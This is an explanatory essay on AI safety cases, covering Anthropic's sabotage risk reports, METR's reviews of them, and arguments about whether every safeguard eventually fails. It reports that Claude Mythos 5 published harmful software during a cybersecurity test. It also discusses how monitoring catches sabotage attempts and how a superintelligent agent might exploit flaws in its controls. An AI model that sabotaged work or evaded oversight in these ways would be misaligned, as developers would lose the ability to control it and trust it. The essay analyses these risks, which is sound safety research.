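| Catastrophic risk | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Chemical or biological weapons of known kinds | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

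Anthropic describes eight ways that sabotage by an AI model could lead to catastrophe, such as the model inserting hidden weaknesses into the company's code or corrupting the training data of later models. It rates the factors that reduce each risk as strong, moderate or weak. The summary gives no numerical probabilities for these ratings. The few numbers concern narrower points, such as a judgement that deliberate underperformance would probably not make a given safety experiment take more than four times as long.

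Anthropic argues in part that it needs to catch only a few attempts at sabotage, because it would then investigate and restrict the model. This argument is strongest when sabotage requires many actions that monitoring could detect. If monitoring has an independent 5% chance of catching each attempt, it has a 92% chance of catching at least one of 50 attempts, but only a 5% chance of catching a single, decisive action. For the pathways that need few actions, Anthropic rates both monitoring and the model's apparent lack of inclination toward sabotage as only moderate protections. It also argues that these pathways are complex, so a model attempting them would probably make mistakes that someone would notice.

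The August 2026 report has a more formal structure, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The August report defines misalignment risk as the expected catastrophic harm that safeguards don't prevent. For each kind of misalignment, it multiplies the probability that it occurs, the expected harm and the fraction of harm left unmitigated. This is close to the general expression for expected harm, but Anthropic again rates the terms in words.

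Anthropic judged that its claims supported a rating of "very low" for the pathways it had analysed, but chose "low" because it had become less certain. This is an informal version of the adjustment that Ord and his co-authors recommend. Without numbers, a reader can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. The labels are also easy to mix up. In June, Anthropic corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 because its summary called the alignment risk "low" while a later section called it "very low".

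Mowshowitz accepts many of the individual conclusions but disputes that the eight pathways are sufficient. He argues that preparing for eight scenarios and ruling them out provides little evidence about a scenario nobody prepared for. The eight-pathway argument also depends heavily on the claim that the models lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If that claim is false, many of the other claims fail too.

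### What outside reviewers concluded

METR reviewed several of these reports, with different amounts of access. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the rating of "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6 but finds several of the supporting claims weak. METR based some of its confidence on the weeks people had already used the model without a major incident. This is better evidence against frequent problems than against a rare catastrophe. By the rule of three, four weeks without a major incident would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an average rate above about three major incidents every four weeks.

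Reviewers can also accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with a survey of Anthropic's staff.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers the August report, only on Anthropic's internal version of the document, and they call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the text, but the reviewers state that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

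METR had much more access for its work on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions freely and described what was missing, but readers can't check the reasoning.

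Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from misaligned agents working inside AI companies.

### Criticisms and replies

People who write a safety case usually want the system to be approved, so they may look mainly for evidence in its favour. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. They had treated the case as paperwork and missed serious dangers.

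Safety engineers call this "paper safety". Some critics of AI safety cases, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, think the format encourages it and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing the safety case alongside a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, but Feakins and colleagues point out that the UK Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected risk cases.

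Barrett and colleagues accept that developers will argue for their own system, as a defence lawyer argues for a client. They want other people to be explicitly assigned to attack the safety case, first inside the company and then outside it. They cite an external review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. One participant attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' lack of bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

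Another criticism is that multiplying uncertain judgements produces false precision. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the method that Barrett and colleagues used, advise caution with absolute probabilities for this reason. Barrett and colleagues agree that credible numbers are hard to obtain, but think that trying to estimate them improves a safety case by showing which doubts matter most. In the software example, the 1% figure may be wrong, but the calculation still shows that slow corruption could raise the risk tenfold. Replacing the numbers with words would leave the uncertainty in place and make it harder to see.

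The hardest flaws to find in a safety case may be assumptions that everyone takes for granted. A logically valid argument can still fail because a safeguard it relies on is switched off. Anthropic's February report listed filters against biological weapons among the company's protections, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that those filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026.

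A test may also cover less than a reader would assume. Three days after Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system.

The clearest example is Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software during a cybersecurity test. After investigating, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that gave conflicting signs about whether it was a simulation and that could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has added such a test and expects that other gaps remain.

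After this admission, the same kind of audit should count for less in the next safety case until there is evidence that it has improved. A trustworthiness argument relies on audits to reveal how a model will behave, and this audit missed a serious problem. The admission doesn't show that the "very low" rating was wrong, because that rating concerned catastrophe, and none occurred. Anthropic also found no sign in the incidents that its models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

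### Finding flaws before and after release

The main ways of correcting a safety case detect different errors, so developers have reason to combine them.

| Method | Errors it is best at finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit doubts | Gaps that the developers can already name | Misses what nobody has imagined |
| Independent review | Bias and weak reasoning | Depends on access and freedom to publish |
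| Staged release | Wrong assumptions about real use | Exposes users to the risk |
| Triggers for reopening the case | Changes after approval | Depends on monitoring and on someone acting |

Doubts are easy to record, but a list of them has no effect unless somebody must act on it. In Barrett and colleagues' method, an unresolved doubt leaves every claim above it unsupported, including the top claim. The developer must refute the doubt, change the system or the argument, or formally accept the remaining risk. Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with the doubts that are most likely to be justified and quickest to investigate, since these could show soonest that the case fails.

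Independent review works best when the developer can't choose whether it happens. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, could request an external review of the August report but had not done so. The METR reviews took place on terms agreed with Anthropic.

For the software agent, a staged release could begin with services whose data the company can easily recreate. Before adding more important services, staff would compare the rate of destructive changes in real use with the rate in tests. The comparison would check the assumption that the tests resemble real work, but it could not safely establish whether important data could be permanently lost.

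Triggers are conditions, set in advance, under which the company must reconsider its safety case. In the example, a new model, wider permissions or more than 100,000 changes a year would each invalidate an assumption. Another trigger could be four or more destructive changes in one month, including those the checks catch. At the claimed limit of 1 in 10,000 changes, the agent would make an average of 0.8 destructive changes a month and would reach four in only about 1% of months. If the true rate were ten times higher, it would reach four in about 97% of months.

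A trigger for something nobody has seen before is much harder to design. Barrett and colleagues point out that monitoring for new kinds of attack is also uncertain, because the developer doesn't know exactly what to look for.

Even a well-designed trigger works only if the developer respects it. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to rewrite or circumvent a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. He accepts that they must sometimes relax their rules, but wants a much higher standard for doing so when a model is about to cross the threshold. For the software agent, the company could require someone outside the team that runs it to approve any change to a trigger, and could suspend the agent's permissions until that person decides.

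## Whether every possible failure eventually occurs

A safety case usually covers a limited period, such as the next year. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that this is not enough for an AI system far more capable than people, because people would have to control it indefinitely and every safeguard eventually fails. The broadest version of this argument is that every possible failure will eventually happen.

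The broad claim is that for each failure a system could have, the probability that it has happened by year t approaches 100% as t increases. A narrower claim is that the probability of at least one serious failure by year t approaches 100%. Yampolskiy's argument requires only the narrower claim, because a single failure could cause a catastrophe.

### The case for eventual failure

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) compiled a timeline of AI failures from 1959 to 2016 and generalised that "an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X". They also pointed out that people have picked locks, escaped from maximum-security prisons, cloned credit cards and broken cryptographic protocols. Their "Fundamental Theorem of Security" is that every security system will eventually fail.

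The claim that every possible failure eventually occurs is a generalisation from history, not a mathematical theorem. The history is also about kinds of safeguard more than individual ones. Thieves have picked many locks, but many others were scrapped without ever being picked. No observation could refute the claim, because a safeguard that has worked for a thousand years might still fail in the next thousand.

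Yampolskiy's later arguments depend more on how long control would have to last. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he compared controlling a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. On another podcast, The Great Simplification (2026), he added that such a machine would have to avoid every mistake, even while it improved itself, dealt with malicious people or came under attack from hackers. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks his argument into premises, one of which is that controlling a superintelligence amounts to writing the most complex software ever made without any bugs and keeping it bug-free for a hundred years or more.

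Yampolskiy (2018), in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, argues that safeguards on a superintelligent system would have to stop every attack, because one failure might leave no chance of recovery. Ordinary security doesn't have to meet this standard: a bank can lose money to fraud every day and stay in business.

Failures also happen sooner when somebody is looking for them. Suppose one input in a trillion triggers a flaw. Users entering a million random inputs a day would take about 2,700 years on average to find it. An attacker who can narrow the possibilities down to a billion, and tries a million a day, will find it within three years. Optimisation can have the same effect without hostile intent, for example when a scorer selects the one candidate answer that exploits its errors.

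*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) describes an extreme version of this idea, which it calls the Universal Exploitability Premise. The premise is that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw that gives access to its most critical functions, and that a superintelligent agent will find it. If that is true, attempts to control such an agent will ultimately fail, and the only remaining option is alignment, which means giving the agent goals that don't lead it to exploit the flaw.

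However, a particular system might have no such flaw, or the flaw might be too hard to find. Defenders might also find it first and remove it. Suppose attackers and defenders find flaws at random times, but defenders work 99 times as fast. Defenders have a 99% chance of finding any given flaw first. If the system has 20 flaws and never gains another, there is an 82% chance that defenders find all of them first. If monthly updates each add one more flaw, that chance falls to 24% after ten years and keeps falling towards zero. Defenders could avoid eventual failure only if their advantage kept growing.

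### When yearly risks add up to certainty

Let h_t be the hazard in year t, meaning the chance of failing in that year given no failure before it. The chance of never failing is the chance of getting through every year in turn:

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × (1 − h₃) × … = ∏(1 − h_t)

The years don't have to be independent, because each year's hazard is the probability of failure given that the system has survived until then. If every hazard is below 1, the chance of never failing is above zero exactly when the hazards have a finite sum.

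The proof uses the fact that the logarithm of 1 − h is never more than −h. The chance of never failing is therefore at most e^(−sum of the hazards), which is zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the hazards must eventually stay below one half, and from then on the logarithm of 1 − h is at least −1.4h. The chance of surviving those later years is therefore at least e^(−1.4 × the sum of their hazards), which is above zero. The chance of surviving the finite number of earlier years is also above zero, so the chance of never failing is too.

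| Hazard in year t | Sum over all years | Failure within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | Infinite | 63% | 99.996% | 100% |
| 1%, halving every year | 2% | 1.99% | 1.99% | 1.99% |
| 1% ÷ t | Infinite | 5.1% | 7.2% | 100% |
| 1% ÷ t² | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Eventual failure is certain unless the hazard falls fast enough for its sum to stay finite. In the third row, the hazard is 0.01% by year 100 and keeps falling, yet failure is still certain in the limit. The hazard within a single task, described earlier, also falls too slowly, since an agent's chance of success still tends to zero as tasks get longer.

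A failure that is certain to occur eventually can also take too long to matter in practice. With a hazard of 1% ÷ t, the chance of failure takes about 10^30 years to reach 50%. Over 14 billion years, about the age of the universe, it would reach only 21%.

The Borel–Cantelli lemmas, two standard results in probability theory, address the related question of whether an event keeps happening for ever. If the event's yearly probabilities have a finite sum, then with probability 1 it happens only finitely many times, whether or not the years are independent. If the sum is infinite and the years are independent, then with probability 1 it happens infinitely often. A finite sum doesn't guarantee safety, because the failure could still happen one or more times.

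If yearly failure probabilities have an infinite sum, failure is certain to occur eventually when the years are independent, but not necessarily otherwise. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of containing a fault that makes it fail every year, and otherwise never fails. Judged in advance, its chance of failing in any given year is 50%, so the yearly probabilities have an infinite sum. But it still has a 50% chance of never failing. Multiplying the yearly chances of survival, each conditional on no earlier failure, gives the correct 50%, because the hazard drops to zero after one year without a failure.

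### Possible failures that never happen

A failure can be possible without having a meaningful chance of occurring each year. A language model that samples from all its possible outputs gives every short passage some chance of appearing. If the tokens in a 100-token passage have an average probability of 1 in 100,000 each, the model will write it about once in 10^500 attempts. At 2.5 billion attempts a day, this would take around 10^488 years. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which makes the probability of some passages exactly zero.

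A system may also be retired before it fails. If it has a 1% chance of failing each year and is used for ten years, it has a 90% chance of never failing. But another system usually takes over its work, and in an endless series of systems that each have a 10% chance of failing, one eventually will. Retirement therefore prevents eventual failure only if successors become safer fast enough or people stop building them. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that people will stop. They argue that a ban on more powerful AI would have to last for thousands of years, and that researchers tend to keep making a system more powerful as long as it seems safe.

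Some failures prevent others. Suppose a project faces two kinds of failure, either of which would end it permanently, with yearly hazards of 0.9% and 0.1%. Either failure would be certain to happen eventually if it were the only one. When the project faces both, whichever happens first rules out the other, so the less likely failure has only about a 10% chance of ever happening. This refutes the claim that every possible failure eventually occurs, but not the narrower claim that some failure does, since one of the two is still certain to end the project.

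Even a failure that is certain to happen may not lead to a catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe six transitions between the start of a dangerous process and a permanent disaster for humanity. For example, the harm has to reach the real world, spread widely and continue despite attempts to stop it. They call for separate evidence for each transition and don't estimate any probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 such processes start each year and each transition has a 10% chance of happening, given the ones before it. A permanent disaster would then happen about once in 10,000 years. This is much rarer than the processes that could lead to it, but if the rates stayed constant, its probability would still approach 100% over time.

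### Failures that a design rules out

Engineers can sometimes make a failure impossible. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) accepts that people can fully verify and control a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe. The game has only 5,478 reachable positions, so a computer can check the program's move in each one. A program that passes will never make an illegal move, however long it runs, provided that the check was correct, the hardware works and nobody changes the code.

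Yampolskiy considers a much harder case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He concludes that people can make such a system safer but never 100% safe, and that anything less isn't enough when humanity's survival is at stake. He also quotes an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI risk researcher, that calling the problem impossible is a claim about every method anyone will ever think of, so one working method would refute it. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the problem is solvable but that nobody will solve it in time.

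*Why They Disagree* attributes to Yampolskiy the premise that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a program, can approach certainty but never reach it. That premise doesn't imply that a verified system will eventually fail, because doubt about a proof isn't a risk that recurs every year. If there is a 1% chance that the proof contains an error, and the system can fail only if it does, the total chance of failure is at most 1%, however long the system runs.

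If a system keeps changing, each new version may raise a new doubt about its safety. In a quotation at the start of *Designing for perpetual control*, Yampolskiy describes the aim as a guarantee that every new iteration is "just as safe". If each version needs its own proof, and each proof has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious error, there is a 63% chance of at least one such error in 1,000 versions. A self-modifying system might also store some of its code elsewhere, so the proof would cover only part of it. A single proof covering all later versions would avoid this accumulation of risk, but it would need a mathematical definition of safe behaviour in the outside world.

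For a similar reason, the comparison with perpetual motion is weaker than it looks. Thermodynamics rules out every perpetual motion machine, but no known law sets a minimum yearly probability of failure for an AI system.

When an interviewer from Info-Tech asked Yampolskiy why he puts the chance of disaster at about 99.99% and not at 100%, he replied that his argument might contain a mistake. Even a small chance of a mistake would justify a figure lower than 99.99%. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and humanity would then have a 50% chance of survival, humanity's overall chance of survival is at least 0.5%, which is 50 times the 0.01% implied by his estimate.

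### Is there a minimum hazard?

*AI Survival Stories* gives several reasons to think that the hazard from very powerful AI can't fall far enough to avoid an eventual disaster. Most safeguards depend on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, which limits their reliability. The authors call this bottlenecking. They also expect safety and danger to fluctuate, because new capabilities will sometimes arrive before anyone knows how to control them. If each new capability brings a period with a 2% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over 100 such periods is 87%.

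If bottlenecks impose any minimum hazard above zero, failure is certain given unlimited time, but how long it takes depends on the minimum. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% and halves every year until it reaches the minimum.

| Minimum yearly hazard | Failure within 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 64% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% |

With the lower minimum hazard, the chance of failure takes about 67,000 years to reach 50%. *AI Survival Stories* doesn't measure this minimum. Several safeguards together can reduce the hazard more than any one alone, although shared weaknesses limit the improvement.

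The paper also replaces "eventually" with a period of a few thousand years, which makes the claim easier to assess. For a 99% chance of getting through 3,000 years without a disaster, the annual risk would have to average no more than about 1 in 300,000. For a 50% chance, it could average about 1 in 4,300.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne don't conclude that disaster is certain. They describe four ways humanity could survive: AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, people ban further development, AI systems have no goals that would lead them to destroy humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of working given that the ones before it have failed, the chance of disaster is about 6%. If each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%. In a reply to critics, they agree that this method gives an upper limit on the risk, since there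 may be ways to survive that they haven't listed.

People who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses also accept that no system is perfectly secure. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) calls it unrealistic to expect technical advances alone to guarantee safety. It recommends repeatedly breaking and fixing systems to make them as hard to break as possible, along with economic measures and regulation. If an attack costs $1 million and gains the attacker $100,000, most attackers won't try it, even if it would work. This approach suits failures that people can survive and learn from, but it offers less protection against an attacker who doesn't care about the cost, or against a failure that leaves nobody to fix the system.

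### Aviation and learning from failure

Commercial aviation shows that a hazard can keep falling for decades. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that passengers' risk of death fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. On average, the risk halved about every nine years.

The hazard per year also depends on the number of passengers, which rose more than tenfold over roughly the same period. If the risk per flight halves every nine years and the number of flights doubles every 13 years, the expected number of crashes a year halves about every 29 years, and its sum over all future years is finite. If the number of flights doubled every eight years, the expected number of crashes a year would rise even though each flight was getting safer. The use of AI could likewise grow faster than its reliability improves.

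Aviation's record is evidence against the idea that complex technology must have a constant hazard rate. It doesn't show that fatal crashes will ever stop, and nobody knows whether the improvement will continue. Much of the improvement came from investigating crashes. Investigators recovered the wreckage and flight recorders and published the causes, so regulators could require changes to every aircraft of the same type.

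AI developers have some advantages over crash investigators. They can record everything an agent does, replay a failure many times with small changes, as Anthropic did after its 2026 incidents, and simultaneously update every copy of a model they host. But they can learn only from failures that someone notices, and Anthropic missed an incident when it first searched its transcripts. They also replace their models every few months, so a lesson about one model may not apply to the next.

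The more serious difference is the size of the worst failures. A plane crash kills hundreds of people at most, and everyone else can learn from it. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker warn against releasing an almost-finished superintelligent system to volunteers to find its remaining bugs, as software companies normally do with their products. Developers would have to learn from near misses and weaker systems, and hope the lessons still applied.

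People don't always stop or restrict a technology after accidents either. *AI Survival Stories* cites the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which made it much harder to build nuclear reactors in the US. But cars kill over a million people a year and haven't been restricted to a similar degree.

### Whether safety measures could make failure worse

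If failure is inevitable, delaying it may make it worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, illustrate this with a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so giving it to her could mean that she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

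- certain failure: a safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths
- getting worse: if you expect the first failure to come when AI is more powerful, you should also expect a worse outcome
- comparison: you expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if you provide safety measures than if you don't
- common decency: you shouldn't do something if you expect it to make things worse

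Together these premises imply that people shouldn't provide AI safety measures. The paper presents this as a puzzle and challenges readers who reject the conclusion to decide which premise is false. It excludes ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because these don't obviously allow the instruments to become more dangerous.

A simple model shows how much the expected harm depends on whether failure is certain. Suppose a failure in the first year would do one unit of harm, and a failure in each later year would do 5% more than one the year before, because AI becomes more powerful. The table counts only harm from the first failure, so the harm is zero if no failure occurs.

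| Yearly hazard | Chance of any failure | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every year | 100% | 1.8 |
| 6% every year | 100% | 4.6 |
| 5% every year | 100% | 20 |
| 10%, halving every year | 19% | 0.2 |

If the hazard is constant, lowering it increases the average harm, as the argument implies. Below about 4.8% a year, the average is infinite. But if safety measures make the hazard fall quickly, most of the harm never happens. The premise that failure is certain therefore assumes that the hazards sum to infinity, which is the point in dispute.

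The argument also weakens if harm has a maximum. Once a failure would kill everyone, delaying it further gives people more years of life without making the result worse. The authors partly accept this, but they aren't sure a maximum exists, since a powerful AI might inflict something worse than death.

### Replies to the climber argument

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne use "Optimism" for the hope that safety will improve faster than danger grows. A finite sum of hazards isn't enough to fulfil this hope. If the potential harm doubled every year while the hazard halved, each year would add about the same expected harm as the last. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that safety can keep up, partly because of bottlenecks and fluctuations. They also argue that safety, unlike damage, needs precision. They compare this to darts, where hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of the board can be more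 than ten times as hard as hitting the board. But not every safety measure needs precision, since some crude ones are effective, such as disconnecting a machine.

Mitigation aims to reduce the harm when a failure happens, like a net below the climber. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne do not object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing drugs against a virus that an AI might release. But they expect mitigation of a final catastrophe to face the same obstacles as prevention, and they note that it can also change when failures happen. If harm grows at an increasing rate over time, spreading out the possible dates of a failure around the same average date increases the average harm. In the model above, a failure certain to come after ten years does 1.6 units of harm, while one equally likely to come immediately or after 20 years does 1.8 on average. They concede that some measures both prevent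 and mitigate, such as handles fixed to the rock, which would help the climber go higher and which she could also grab to slow her fall.

The authors call replies that look beyond the first failure "holism". One such reply is that people learn from failures and make later ones less likely. The authors answer that if chalk is a bad idea for one climb, it is a bad idea for every climb. This assumes that each climb ends in a fall, whatever the climber has learned. The aviation record suggests that learning can lower the hazard, but it also partly supports the authors, because the industry learned from crashes it could survive.

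Another reply is that AI's benefits could outweigh even a final catastrophe, which the authors consider too speculative to rely on.

They take more seriously the objection that a smaller first disaster doesn't always mean less harm overall. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though it makes the first attack larger. They accept this, but reply that with AI nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen anyway, and that safety measures might bring the final one closer by attracting investment. That is possible, but the case against safety measures then depends on how developers and investors react, which the climber example leaves out.

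*AI Survival Stories* describes one way an early accident could prevent a later one. In its example, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because no disaster has occurred, nobody restricts AI development, and a more powerful system destroys humanity in 2040. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned further development in time.

How strongly this counts against preventing the accident depends on a very small change in the probability of a later catastrophe. If the accident would have killed a million people and the catastrophe kills 8 billion, preventing the accident leads to more deaths on average if it raises the probability of the catastrophe by more than 1 in 8,000. Nobody can measure a change that small. An accident could also make the catastrophe more likely, for instance by starting a military race. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say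 the size of the effect is hard to estimate, and they don't think it rules out preventing any particular accident. They propose preparing to use any accident that does happen to build support for a ban, and they stress in their reply to critics that this doesn't mean causing accidents.

A commenter on LessWrong's page about *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* objected that some safety advocates mainly want a pause in AI development. A pause is more like telling the climber to stop than giving her chalk. It would keep AI less powerful while it lasted, so the comparison premise would be false for a pause. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne suggest that their conclusion, if taken seriously, could support a ban on some AI research or restrictions on hardware.
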